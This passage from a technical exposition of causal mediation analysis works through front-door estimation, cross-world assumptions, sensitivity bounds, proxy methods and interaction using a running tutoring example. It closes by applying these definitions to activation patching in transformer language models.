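The difference also shows in what a school could do. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) split a treatment into components that act on different variables, so that a future trial could assign each component separately. A school could hand out a tutor's homework without the tutor, which would change practice only through the direct arrow. It could also give pupils only encouragement, which would affect every pathway through confidence. But it has no way to make pupils confident while they practise and not while they sit the exam. Robins and colleagues prove that their approach stays closely linked to the one based on nested counterfactuals such as Y(0,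 M(1)), except when there is a recanting witness.

### What happens to assumption M3

The general result of Fulcher and colleagues excludes the extra arrow through assumption M3. Under M3, a pupil's mark at a given level of tutoring and practice, Y(d, m), is independent of how much she would practise, M(d\*). With the arrow, M(d\*) contains 0.6 times the noise in confidence and Y(d, m) contains 3 times that noise. Their covariance is 1.8, so M3 is false. The formula then gives a population intervention indirect effect of 2.46 × 0.5 = 1.23 instead of 0.74.

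Recording confidence only partly repairs M3. It makes pupils with the same tutoring and confidence comparable, but M3 also relates what a pupil would do under one treatment to her mark under another. Fulcher and colleagues therefore note that, for natural effects, the exposure must not cause any mediator–outcome confounder, even a measured one.

The cross-world part of M3 can also fail when the observable data show no problem. Robins and colleagues imagine a trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, in a region where shops already sell it. The cause is being in the trial rather than in a comparison group outside it, the mediator is taking the drug, and the outcome is eyesight nine months later. In some patients the drug triggers an immune reaction that damages the eye, and trial participants can go to a clinic that treats the reaction. People also differ in how readily they accept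 medical care.

Inside the trial, a coin flip determines who takes the drug, so takers and non-takers are comparable. They are also comparable outside the trial. People who readily accept care are more likely to buy the drug there, but this trait affects eyesight only through the treatments people receive, and there is no clinic outside the trial. However, the people who would buy the drug outside the trial are also the ones who would use the clinic inside it. M(0) and Y(1, m) are related, but we could not detect this from either group's data.

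Without the cross-world assumption, the effect can only be bounded. Robins and colleagues give bounds for a yes-or-no mediator and outcome when nothing confounds the exposure. Suppose half of unexposed people have the mediator, and the outcome occurs in 70% of exposed people with the mediator and 30% of exposed people without it. Under the assumption, 50% of people would have the outcome if they were exposed but their mediator stayed at its unexposed level. That figure could be anywhere from 20% to 80% if the assumption is dropped.

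### How strong would the influence have to be?

When the researcher has not measured confidence, one option is to ask how much influence from N to M it would take to overturn the result. Thoemmes and Kim (2023), in *Bias and Sensitivity Analyses for Linear Front-Door Models*, derive what the front-door method returns when its assumptions fail. They rescale every variable to a variance of 1 and use these symbols:

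- α is the effect of the cause on the mediator, and β is the effect of the mediator on the outcome.
- γ is the effect of the cause on the outcome by all other routes.
- δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are the strengths of hidden confounding between cause and outcome, between cause and mediator, and between mediator and outcome. Each is the product of a hidden variable's two coefficients.

The product of the two regression coefficients is then

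(α + δ₂) × [β + (δ₃ − δ₁δ₂) / (1 − (α + δ₂)²)]

If δ₂ and δ₃ are both zero, this reduces to αβ, the effect through the mediator, however large δ₁ and γ are. The arrow from N to M makes δ₃ nonzero, because the part of confidence that tutoring does not explain influences both practice and marks. If δ₂ is still zero, the error in the estimated pathway effect is αδ₃ / (1 − α²).

The denominator is the share of the mediator's variance that the cause leaves unexplained, so the same confounding produces a larger error when the cause explains more of that variance. Dividing by 1 − α² raises the error by about a tenth when α = 0.3 and multiplies it by more than five when α = 0.9. Thoemmes and Kim call this bias amplification. In the original units of the tutoring example, the error is 0.74 × 1.8 / 1.36 ≈ 0.98, the difference between 2.46 and 1.48.

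Errors can also cancel. Someone who mistook practice for the whole mechanism would report a total effect of 2.46, which is closer to the true 2.68 than the 3.18 from a plain regression of marks on tutoring, but only because leaving out confidence removes 1.2 while the open path adds 0.98. Thoemmes and Kim compared the two estimators of the total effect over a grid of coefficients from −0.9 to 0.9. When every assumption could fail, the front-door estimate was at least as accurate in only 27% of combinations. Imposing exhaustiveness raised this to 67%, and also removing confounding between mediator and outcome raised it to 90%. The grid gives every combination equal weight, however implausible, so these percentages don't measure how often the front-door estimate would be at least as accurate in practice. The comparison also counts γ as an error, though it isn't one for someone who wants only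 the effect through the mediator.

Thoemmes and Kim carry out a sensitivity analysis by adding a "phantom" variable, for which there are no data, to the model. The researcher fixes its coefficients at assumed values, re-estimates the effect, and repeats this with other values. The table does the same for the tutoring example, where the phantom variable is the part of confidence that tutoring doesn't explain.

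| Assumed effect of N on M × effect of N on Y | Corrected effect through practice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.46 |
| 0.9 | 1.97 |
| 1.8 (the true value) | 1.48 |
| 3.0 | 0.83 |
| 4.5 | about 0 |

Even the correct row gives only the combined effect of all paths through practice. To isolate the 1.0 for D → M → Y, we would also have to assume how much of the 0.74 comes from confidence.

Thoemmes and Kim's application resembles the tutoring example. They used data on 935 Korean students to estimate how students' belief in their maths ability affects their score on the national university entrance exam, with weekly hours of maths study as the mediator. Students with one more point of self-belief scored 2.00 points higher. The front-door estimate was 0.51 points, the product of 0.59 more hours of study and 0.86 points per hour.

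Thoemmes and Kim suggest that self-belief might also raise scores by reducing anxiety in the exam. This second pathway would not bias the estimate for study hours unless calmer students also study more, in which case δ₃ is positive. Thoemmes and Kim found that the estimate stops being statistically significant once δ₃ exceeds about 0.1, compared with about 0.2 for confounding between self-belief and study hours. A hidden variable would need standardized coefficients of only about 0.32 on both study hours and scores to produce a δ₃ of 0.1. By their formula, a δ₃ of about 0.19 would account for the whole estimate. Conscientiousness, which they mention as a possible confounder, could easily be that strong, so the evidence for an effect through study hours seems fragile.

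Poor measurement can also leave partly open the paths that conditioning is supposed to block. If pupils misreport their tutoring, those who report the same amount still differ somewhat in how much they received. Conditioning on reported tutoring then removes only part of the association through wealth and confidence, and Thoemmes and Kim show that the remaining part grows with the share of the recorded variation that is error. Error in the mediator itself usually shrinks the estimate.

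### Proxies for the hidden variable

Sensitivity analysis makes up for missing data with assumptions about the size of coefficients. Proxy methods, such as Bai and colleagues' estimator, instead use imperfect measurements of the hidden variable, which requires assumptions about how those measurements arise. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding of the Mediator* (Guo, Wen and Shpitser, 2026) includes the same identification result as Bai and colleagues and adds two more.

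All three results allow for some hidden variables that confound only the cause and the outcome, as in Pearl's graph, and others that also influence the mediator. The researcher needs two proxies, Z and W, for those that influence the mediator. In the tutoring example, if wealth influences practice directly, the proxies might be a family's postcode and the number of books at home. All three results require that the proxies have no direct link to each other, but they differ in what else each proxy may be linked to.

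| Result | Z may also be linked to | W may also be linked to | What must vary enough with wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (also in Bai and colleagues) | Tutoring | Marks | Z |
| Second | Practice | Tutoring and marks | Z and W |
| Third | Tutoring and practice | Nothing else | Z, W and marks |

Completeness is the requirement that a proxy vary enough with the hidden variable. If wealth has three levels, the distributions of the proxy at those levels must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the other two. A proxy with only two values cannot satisfy this. With variables that take more values, researchers cannot test completeness, because the test would need data on wealth.

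The first two results also require bridge functions. One of these is a function of W whose average, at each level of wealth, reproduces the distribution of marks for pupils with a given amount of tutoring and practice. The researcher can solve for it from the observed variables and use it in place of wealth in the formula. The third result doesn't need bridge functions, but it requires that the distribution of marks differ between any two levels of wealth. It recovers the joint distribution of all the variables, including wealth, except for the labels on the levels of wealth. Guo, Wen and Shpitser tested their estimators only on simulated data, so it is unclear how often real proxies come close to meeting these conditions.

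Unlike their hidden variable, which is a cause of the treatment, confidence is a consequence of the treatment. Proxies for confidence, such as a questionnaire and a teacher's rating, could still be useful, because the algebra of the first result is the same whichever way the arrow between tutoring and the hidden variable points. But the formula holds the hidden variable fixed while it changes the treatment, so in the running example it would give 1.0, the effect of D → M → Y alone, and leave out the effect of the extra practice that comes from greater confidence. Reporting 1.0 as the effect of everything through practice would understate that effect by a third.

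If only one proxy is available, or completeness is doubtful, we may still be able to bound the effect. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* by Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assumes that a bridge function exists, but not that the data determine it. The paper's simplest bounds apply to a yes-or-no treatment with a hidden confounder and one proxy that the treatment does not influence. We can use them for the second step of the front-door method, with practice as the treatment and confidence as the confounder.

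Suppose a teacher rates 60% of pupils who practise a lot as confident and 40% of equally tutored pupils who practise little. Those who practise a lot average 60 marks. To bound what the others would average if they practised a lot, we multiply 60 by the smallest and largest ratios between the two groups' shares of a rating. The ratio is 0.4 / 0.6 for "confident" and 0.6 / 0.4 for "not confident", so the average lies between 40 and 90. This range is very wide even though the imbalance is modest. If the teacher's ratings were the same in both groups, the ratios would be 1 and the bounds would meet at 60. Ghassami and colleagues also derive bounds for front-door models in which the mediator is hidden and only a proxy is available.

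### What could justify leaving out the arrow

Data on the cause, the mediator and the outcome cannot show whether the arrow exists, so the justification for omitting it has to come from knowledge of how the mediator gets its value. The justification is strongest when the mediator follows a known rule. Fulcher and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, where the researcher typically knows or controls how the system chooses a recommendation. In their Zanzibar study, a family's worry about being classed as high risk could not change the amount that the app recommended. In the study of tipping, a passenger's feeling of generosity about a cheap fare could not affect whether another passenger appeared on the same route.

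Timing can help when there is no rule. If tutoring builds confidence only after a month or two, a researcher could measure practice in the first two weeks, before the added confidence could plausibly affect it. But the estimate would cover only the effect of early practice, which may be a small part of what the researcher wanted to know.

A researcher could also run a second study that assigns practice hours at random. Random assignment removes every arrow into practice, so this study would recover the effect of 2 marks per unit of practice. Multiplying that by the 0.74 from the original data would give 1.48. This calculation requires linear equations, because otherwise the recanting witness problem still prevents the pathway's effect from being identified.

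The arrow from the unmeasured pathway to the measured one is hardest to rule out when people choose the mediator themselves. Suppose an economist wants to know how much of the wage gap between mothers and other women comes from working fewer hours, and has data on hours but not on discrimination by employers. Leaving out the arrow means assuming that discrimination does not affect hours, but a mother who has been passed over for promotion may well stop working overtime. Measuring her hours before the promotion decision would rule out an effect of that decision, but her employer's treatment of her in earlier years could still have affected them.

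## When pathways interact in their effect on the outcome

Even if confidence (N) has no influence on practice (M), the effects of the two pathways on marks may not be additive. A confident pupil might get more out of an hour of practice than a timid one, because she attempts harder questions. How much tutoring raises marks through practice then depends on how it affects confidence.

The other assumption called "no interaction" is that pathways add in the outcome, meaning that the effect of one is the same whatever state the others are in. Formally, Y(d, m) − Y(d, m′) must not depend on d, where Y(d, m) is a pupil's mark with tutoring d and practice m. The value of d sets the state of every pathway that bypasses practice, including the one through confidence. If this assumption fails, "the effect through practice" no longer refers to a single number. The failure does not make practice any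 more confounded, so it does not cause the kind of bias that an arrow from N to M does.

### Pure and total indirect effects

Suppose we compare tutoring at 1 with tutoring at 0. We can change practice alone while the other pathways are in their untutored state, or while they are in their tutored state, which gives two indirect effects:

- The pure indirect effect is the average of Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). This is what untutored pupils would gain by practising as much as a tutor would lead them to.
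- The total indirect effect is the average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)). This is what tutored pupils would lose by practising only as much as they would without a tutor.
- The pure direct effect is the average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), the gain from tutoring if practice stayed at its untutored level.
- The mediated interaction is the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect.

Adding and subtracting Y(1, M(0)) splits the total effect in two, and the definition of mediated interaction then splits it in three:

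total effect = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] = total indirect + pure direct

total effect = pure indirect + mediated interaction + pure direct

*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) introduced the pure direct effect, which Pearl later renamed the "natural" direct effect. The term "natural indirect effect" is ambiguous. Pearl uses it for the pure indirect effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), while Tyler VanderWeele and Fulcher et al. use it for the total indirect effect.

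A head teacher needs the pure indirect effect if she wants untutored pupils to practise more, and the total indirect effect if she worries that tutored pupils will stop doing the extra practice. These effects can differ greatly. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack the disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero and the mediated interaction is the entire effect.

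### The example with a product term

We return to the original equations, in which M = 0.5D + noise and N = 0.4D + noise, and add the product of practice and confidence to the mark:

Y = 2M + 3N + MN + U + noise

Each unit of practice is now worth 2 + N marks. Moving tutoring from 0 to 1 raises average practice from 0 to 0.5 and average confidence from 0 to 0.4. The noise in practice is independent of the noise in confidence, so the average of MN is the product of the two averages. This gives the average mark in each of the four combinations:

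| | Practice as without tutoring | Practice as with tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else as without tutoring | 0 | 1.0 |
| Everything else as with tutoring | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The pure direct effect is 1.2 and the pure indirect effect is 1.0. The total indirect effect is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2, so the mediated interaction is 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2. The total effect is therefore 1.2 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 2.4.

VanderWeele further splits the pure direct effect into two parts, as *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes. The first is the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of tutoring when everyone's practice is fixed at some reference value m. The second is the reference interaction, which is the pure direct effect minus the controlled direct effect. In the example, the controlled direct effect is 1.2 + 0.4m. If we choose m = 0, it is 1.2 and the reference interaction is zero. If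 we choose m = 1, it is 1.6 and the reference interaction is −0.4. The mediated interaction is 0.2 in both cases because its definition doesn't involve m.

### What the front-door formula returns

A researcher who has only D, M and Y can't see confidence, but pupils with tutoring D have an average confidence of 0.4D. With enough data, the researcher will therefore find

E(Y | D, M) = 2M + 1.7D + 0.4DM − 0.25

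Among pupils with tutoring D, each unit of practice adds 2 + 0.4D marks. The front-door formula averages this over the observed distribution of tutoring, whose mean is 0.5, which gives 2.2. Tutoring raises practice by 0.5, so the formula's value is 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1 marks higher for D = 1 than for D = 0.

This quantity has a causal meaning, although it is neither the pure nor the total indirect effect. If every pupil kept her actual tutoring and confidence, and we moved only her practice from its level under no tutoring to its level under one unit, the average mark would rise by 1.1. Fulcher and colleagues' assumptions M2 and M3 still hold, because M(d\*) contains only the noise in practice and Y(d, m) contains everything except that noise. Wen and colleagues report that Inoue and colleagues estimated this kind of contrast in an earlier study of chronic pain and opioids, under the name "path-specific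 front-door effect".

The contrast averages over the states of the other pathways in a given population, so it depends on the population. It falls halfway between 1.0 and 1.2 only because average tutoring is 0.5. In a school where average tutoring was 1.5, pupils would be more confident on average, and the contrast would be 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.3. The table shows which claims a researcher could make from the estimate of 1.1.

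| Claim | Requires practice and confidence to add? | True value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| With other pathways as they are now, the extra practice is worth 1.1 marks | No | 1.1 |
| Untutored pupils would gain 1.1 marks from the extra practice | Yes | 1.0 |
| Tutored pupils would lose 1.1 marks without it | Yes | 1.2 |
| The extra practice is worth 1.1 marks in a school with average tutoring of 1.5 | Yes | 1.3 |
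| The total effect is the sum of what each pathway does on its own | Yes | 2.4, while the sum is 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2 |

The regression equation seems to let us recover the pure and total indirect effects separately. A unit of practice adds 2 marks at D = 0 and 2.4 marks at D = 1, and multiplying these by 0.5 gives the correct effects, 1.0 and 1.2. This works because wealth and practice have additive effects on the mark, as *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* (2018) requires.

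If we replace MN with MU, so that practice helps wealthy pupils more, this condition fails. The pure and total indirect effects are both 1.0, but tutored pupils are wealthier, so the regression gives 0.875 at D = 0 and 1.125 at D = 1. The researcher would report that practice interacts with tutoring, when it actually interacts with wealth. The front-door contrast averages over the whole population and correctly returns 1.0.

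Interaction also affects which statistical model to use. When the mark includes an MN term, the population intervention indirect effect, which compares pupils' actual practice with their untutored practice, is 0.95. The pupils with the most tutoring gain the most practice, and they also tend to be the most confident. A plug-in estimator without a DM term gives 0.55, the product of 0.5, 2.2 and the average tutoring of 0.5. Adding the DM term corrects this, even though the researcher doesn't observe any pupil's confidence.

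### No interaction as an identifying assumption

Additivity makes the two indirect effects equal. It can also replace the cross-world assumption, which relates what a person would do under one treatment to their outcome under another.

Robins and Greenland asked which experiments could separate direct from indirect effects. Randomizing the exposure isn't enough, even in a crossover trial, where each person experiences both conditions. Such a trial could measure a pupil's mark and amount of practice with a tutor and without one, but not the mark she would get with a tutor if she practiced as much as she does without one.

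Suppose a second randomization blocks the mediator for some pupils, for instance by preventing them from practising at home. If exposure and mediator never interact, this trial can separate the two effects. The effect of tutoring among the pupils who can't practise is the direct effect, and the rest of the total effect is the indirect effect. With interaction, the trial can't separate them, but it can still estimate how much of the total effect would disappear if practice were blocked. In the example with the product term, fixing practice at zero halves the effect of tutoring, from 2.4 to 1.2.

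Robins's version of the assumption requires each pupil's Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) to be the same for every m, though it may differ between pupils. Under this assumption, a pupil's direct effect at any fixed amount of practice equals her direct effect at M(0), so we don't need to know how much she would have practised without a tutor.

*A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* (Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman, 2004) examines what happens when epidemiologists split an effect without this assumption. Epidemiologists usually estimate an exposure's effect before and after adjusting for a possible mediator and attribute the difference to mediation. The paper cites a study that reported a weaker link between education and breast cancer after adjusting for reproductive history, and concluded that this history largely explained the link.

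Kaufman and colleagues constructed two populations in which exposure, mediator and outcome each took only two values. Exposure was random, nothing confounded the mediator and the outcome, and neither exposure nor mediator ever prevented the outcome. Exposure and mediator interacted in their effect on the outcome for no one in the first population and for 57% of people in the second.

| | No interaction | Interaction |
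|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.565 | 0.470 |
| Direct effect with the mediator fixed at 0; at 1 | 0.379; 0.379 | 0.101; 0.567 |
| Total effect minus that direct effect | 0.185; 0.185 | 0.369; −0.097 |
| Exposure's effect on mediator × mediator's effect on outcome | 0.185 | 0.102 |
| True pure indirect effect; total indirect effect | 0.185; 0.185 | 0.030; 0.162 |

Both methods give the right answer when the pathways don't interact. When they do, subtraction gives either more than twice the total indirect effect or a negative number, even though no one in the population is harmed.

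The product of 0.102 is useful, though Kaufman and colleagues dismiss it as not being a meaningful average of the two true values. They assumed that half the population is exposed, which makes the product the front-door contrast. If the cross-world assumption held, it would equal the midpoint of the pure and total indirect effects, which is close at 0.096. The two differ because the mediator has a somewhat different effect on people whose mediator responds to exposure than on everyone else. Without interaction, the absence of ordinary confounding would have ruled this difference out.

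Individual-level additivity is false if the direct effect differs between levels of an unconfounded mediator. But finding the same effect at both levels doesn't confirm additivity, because opposite interactions may cancel out. Suppose half of all pupils pass only if they have both a tutor and practice, while the other half need just one of the two. Tutoring then raises the pass rate by 50 percentage points whether or not pupils practise, even though the two interact for every pupil. Kaufman and colleagues consider an exact balance unlikely in practice, and accept equal effects as rough support for the assumption if there is also a good case against confounding.

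Whether effects add also depends on how we measure them. If tutoring doubles a pupil's chance of passing, practice triples it, and the two together multiply it by six, the effects don't add as differences in probability. Epidemiologists often report risk ratios, which don't generally split into direct and indirect parts. Even in the population without interaction, a common formula based on risk ratios puts the mediator's share of the effect at 22.8%, while the true share is 32.8%.

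### When the cause affects a confounder of the mediator

Additivity is especially useful when confidence influences practice. In the earlier version of the example, which had an arrow from confidence to practice, confidence was a recanting witness, so the effect along all paths through practice (1.48) was not identifiable without further assumptions.

Suppose a lottery assigns tutoring, so that wealth no longer confounds its effect on marks. If the mark is the sum of one contribution from practice and another from the other pathways, the pure direct effect equals the effect of tutoring with practice fixed at any value. The researcher can estimate this effect from data on confidence, and it is 1.2. Subtracting it from the total effect of 2.68 gives an effect through practice of 1.48. The equations don't have to be linear, so practice could have diminishing returns. But the method requires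 the total effect, so the researcher can't use it when tutoring and marks are still confounded.

van der Laan and Petersen (2004), in *Estimation of Direct and Indirect Causal Effects in Longitudinal Studies*, regard individual-level additivity as very restrictive and propose a weaker condition. Their example is HIV treatment, which raises the number of immune cells partly by reducing the amount of virus in the blood. The treatment may help more at one viral load than at another. However, among patients with the same background characteristics, its direct benefit at a fixed viral load must be unrelated to the viral load they would have had without treatment.

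In the tutoring example with both the arrow from N to M and the product MN, the direct benefit at practice m is 0.4 × (3 + m) for every pupil, so the condition holds and the pure direct effect is 1.2. But if the noise in a pupil's confidence were drawn independently under each treatment, pupils with low untutored confidence would gain more confidence from tutoring and would also have practised less without it. The condition would then fail and the pure direct effect would be 0.6, even though the observable data would be the same. The condition is easier to satisfy than additivity, but it is still a cross-world assumption that we can't check from the data.

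Another option is to estimate a different effect. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) recounts Robins's 2003 proposal to assign each person a mediator value drawn at random from a chosen distribution. For example, we could give each untutored pupil the practice hours of a randomly chosen tutored pupil. The effect of this intervention is identifiable without additivity or a cross-world assumption, even if tutoring affects a measured confounder. But it may not describe a mechanism that operates in any individual. Suppose tutoring leads only boarders to practise more, while practice improves only day pupils' marks. Tutoring then raises nobody's mark through practice, but the random assignment would raise the average mark because some day pupils would receive the boarders' extra hours.

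### From one pathway to the total effect

If pathways add, the sign of the missing pathways' effect determines whether the front-door contrast understates or overstates the total effect, as Morgan and Winship noted. Interaction complicates this rule. Suppose that a share p of pupils have a tutor and that the indirect effects are the same for tutored and untutored pupils. The contrast is then (1 − p) times the pure indirect effect plus p times the total indirect effect. Subtracting it from the total effect leaves

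(1 − p) × (direct effect with practice at its tutored level) + p × (direct effect with practice at its untutored level)

In the running example, the direct effects are 1.4 and 1.2. With average tutoring of 0.5 in place of p, the shortfall is 2.4 − 1.1 = 1.3. The contrast is a lower bound on the total effect if tutoring can't lower marks by other routes at either level of practice.

Knowing the sign of the direct effect at only one level of practice isn't enough to tell whether the contrast overstates or understates the total effect. If confidence entered the mark as −0.3N instead of 3N, with MN unchanged, the direct effect would be −0.12 with practice at its untutored level and 0.08 at its tutored level. The total effect would be 1.08, so the contrast of 1.1 would slightly overstate it. With fewer tutored pupils, the contrast would understate the total effect.

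Partial information about the missing pathway can give upper and lower bounds on the effect. In *Bounds on Causal Effects and Application to High Dimensional Data*, Li and Pearl (2021) consider two mediators that together satisfy the front-door conditions, only one of which the researcher has measured. For the other, the researcher knows at most how common each value is. Their method applies the front-door formula to the two mediators together, under every way of filling in the missing one that agrees with this information and the recorded data. The smallest and largest results are the bounds.

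Suppose half of a school's pupils have a tutor, and 70% of those pass. We want to know what share of pupils would pass if everyone had a tutor. Tutored pupils who pass make up 35% of the school. Anywhere from none to all of the untutored half might pass if they had a tutor, so the share lies between 35% and 85%. These are the general bounds of Tian and Pearl, which hold for any causal graph. Data on practice alone can't narrow them, because the other pathways could have almost any effect on pupils who don't yet have a tutor.

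The researcher also knows that 75% of tutored pupils practise a lot. Among untutored pupils, 60% of those who practise a lot pass, compared with 20% of those who practise little. If untutored pupils practised as much as tutored pupils and nothing else changed, 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of them would pass. Suppose a school survey also shows that 10% of all pupils are confident, but doesn't identify them. We also assume that practice and confidence are unrelated among pupils with the same tutoring, as the graph implies. Li and Pearl point out that such constraints can tighten the bounds.

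The most extreme possibility is that every confident pupil is untutored and would lose that confidence with a tutor. Confident pupils would then be 20% of the untutored half. If they all fail now, the 50% who pass come from the other 80%, whose pass rate is 62.5%. If they all pass now, the others' pass rate is 37.5%. With a tutor, the whole untutored half would pass at the rate of pupils without confidence, so the overall pass rate would be between about 54% and 66%. If we also know that tutoring never lowers confidence and confidence never lowers marks, the range narrows to 60–65%.

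Li and Pearl give a numerical example only for the related problem of a partly measured set of confounders, not for mediators. In simulated data on 700 patients, the general bounds on the recovery rate if everyone took a drug were 0.23 and 0.95. Using patients' blood type and the share of people under 70 raised the lower bound to 0.47. They recommend the midpoint, 0.71, as an estimate, and the true rate was 0.75. But nothing in the data favors the middle of the range over its ends, so reporting both bounds seems safer.

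### Redefining the cause

Some decisions depend on an effect other than the total effect of the original cause. An intervening variable replaces that cause with one that a policy can change, such as the doctor's perception of a patient's pain in the opioid example. Wen and colleagues suggest that a training course could teach doctors to prescribe as they would for a patient without chronic pain.

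Exhaustiveness then has to hold only for the doctor's perception, not for the pain itself. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the perception might also affect prescriptions of other painkillers, but they consider these unlikely to cause deaths. An interaction between opioids and the other consequences of pain is not a problem, because the policy doesn't change those consequences.

In the tutoring example, suppose tutors increase practice only by setting homework, and homework affects marks only through practice. The 1.1 is then the total effect on marks of moving everyone's homework from its level with no tutoring to its level with one unit of tutoring, while leaving tutoring itself unchanged.

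Using an intervening variable can also avoid the recanting witness problem. Wen and colleagues consider patients whose pain leads to depression and then to antidepressants, which may affect both mortality and whether a doctor prescribes opioids. The effect defined by Fulcher and colleagues is not identifiable in this case, because it depends on each patient's antidepressant use both with and without pain. Changing the doctor's perception of the pain doesn't change the patient's antidepressant use, so the effect of the new prescribing policy is still identifiable if the researcher has recorded that use.

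## Measuring one component's pathway in a neural network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts do, use the definitions of mediation analysis but measure the effects by direct experiment. They can do this because one extra run of the network gives the counterpart of a quantity that nobody can observe in the tutoring study, the mark an untutored pupil would get if she practised as much as a tutor would have led her to. They therefore don't need most of the tutoring study's assumptions, but they must still assume additivity.

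### Components as mediators

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers (a vector). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. At the end, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities.

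Heads and MLPs don't replace the vector they receive. Each one computes an output from it and adds that output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write a layer as two sums, which in simplified notation are:

- z = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + hₙ(x)
- new x = z + MLP(z)

Here x is the stream as it enters the layer, and h₁ to hₙ are the layer's heads. The bare x in the first sum and the bare z in the second carry the results of all earlier layers past this layer's components.

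The input prompt is the cause, the output of one component is the mediator, and some measure of the model's prediction is the outcome. The bypass is everything that carries information around the component to later layers. For a head, it is x and the outputs of the other heads in its layer. For an MLP, it is z. Some models, such as the Pythia family, run the heads and the MLP of a layer in parallel, so a head's bypass also includes the MLP's output.

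In the tutoring study, every missing arrow needed a defence, but here the program itself supplies the graph. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network's computation graph is by definition its full causal graph. In this graph, exhaustiveness fails for any single head or MLP, because the residual stream always provides a path around it. The other pathways also influence the measured one, because a head's input contains the outputs of earlier components, which also reach later layers without passing through the head. Every earlier component therefore has the position that confidence has in the tutoring graph when there is an arrow from confidence to practice.

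### What "unobserved" means when every number is readable

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts neural networks with the weather and the economy. Researchers can measure and set a network's variables with perfect precision, so in one sense they already know all the low-level causal facts. But these facts are vectors and weights that people don't understand.

A pathway in a network can be "unobserved" because the analysis leaves it out. A researcher who studies one attention head treats everything else as a single pathway around it, although she could inspect every value in that pathway.

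She may also be able to record something without being able to describe it. A common way to describe an activation (the output of some part of the network on a given input) is to learn a dictionary of features, for instance with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites the activation as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. The sum usually doesn't match the activation exactly, so

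activation = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

where each d is a direction and each f is its strength. The researcher can calculate the error by subtraction, but the dictionary gives no account of what information it carries. If she changes f₁ and keeps the error, the error becomes part of the bypass. If she replaces the activation with the sum alone, she has also set the error to zero, and any change in the prediction mixes the two interventions. Mueller and colleagues distinguish mediators that are native to the model, such as heads, from those that a separate module learns. Patching a head's whole output leaves no such remainder.

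### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another and measures how the prediction changes. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced this use of mediation analysis to the study of language models.

Suppose the clean prompt is "Anna and Ben were at the station. Ben gave the ticket to", which a good model continues with "Anna". The corrupted prompt has "Carl" in place of the second "Ben", so no name repeats and the model has no reason to prefer Anna to Ben. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. We measure the outcome as Anna's logit minus Ben's, and we want to know how much of the difference between the prompts passes through one head. This takes four runs, or forward passes:

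1. Run the clean prompt and store the head's output.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store the head's output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the head's output with the stored clean one. This is denoising.
4. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the head's output with the stored corrupted one. This is noising.

The patch doesn't affect anything before the head or beside it. Later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream, so the measured effect includes every route from the head to the prediction, including those through later heads. Suppose the four runs give these logit differences:

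| | Head's output from the corrupted prompt | Head's output from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass from the corrupted prompt | 0 | 1.0 |
| Bypass from the clean prompt | 2.5 | 4.0 |

This table has the same form as the one for practice and confidence. Let 1 stand for the clean prompt, which we treat as the treatment, and 0 for the corrupted prompt. Denoising compares the two cells in the top row:

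Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 1.0 − 0 = 1.0

This is the pure indirect effect. Noising compares the two cells in the bottom row:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5

This is the total indirect effect. The total effect of 4.0 is the sum of the pure direct effect (2.5), the pure indirect effect, and the mediated interaction (0.5).

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that these correspondences hold for any head or MLP. Later layers receive only the sum of the bypass and the component's output, so we can write the outcome as a function Φ(r, h) of the bypass r and the output h. Primes mark corrupted values. Denoising computes Φ(r′, h) − Φ(r′, h′), and noising computes Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h′). Both differences give the effect of changing the component's output from h′ to h, but denoising holds the bypass at r′ while noising holds it at r.

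Noising and denoising can give very different results when two heads contribute to the same answer. Suppose two heads in the same layer both detect the repeated name, and either is enough to produce the answer. Noising one of them changes nothing, because the other is still intact in the bypass, but denoising either one restores the whole effect. If the answer instead requires both heads, noising either one destroys the effect, and denoising only one restores none of it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues credit Heimersheim and Nanda with tracing this difference to such OR and AND arrangements.

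The term "natural indirect effect" is ambiguous here too. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use it for the result of noising, and Vig and colleagues use it for the result of denoising. Which effect counts as pure also depends on which prompt is the baseline. If we call the corrupted prompt the treatment, the same four runs give a pure indirect effect of −1.5 and a total indirect effect of −1.0. The mediated interaction is 0.5 either way.

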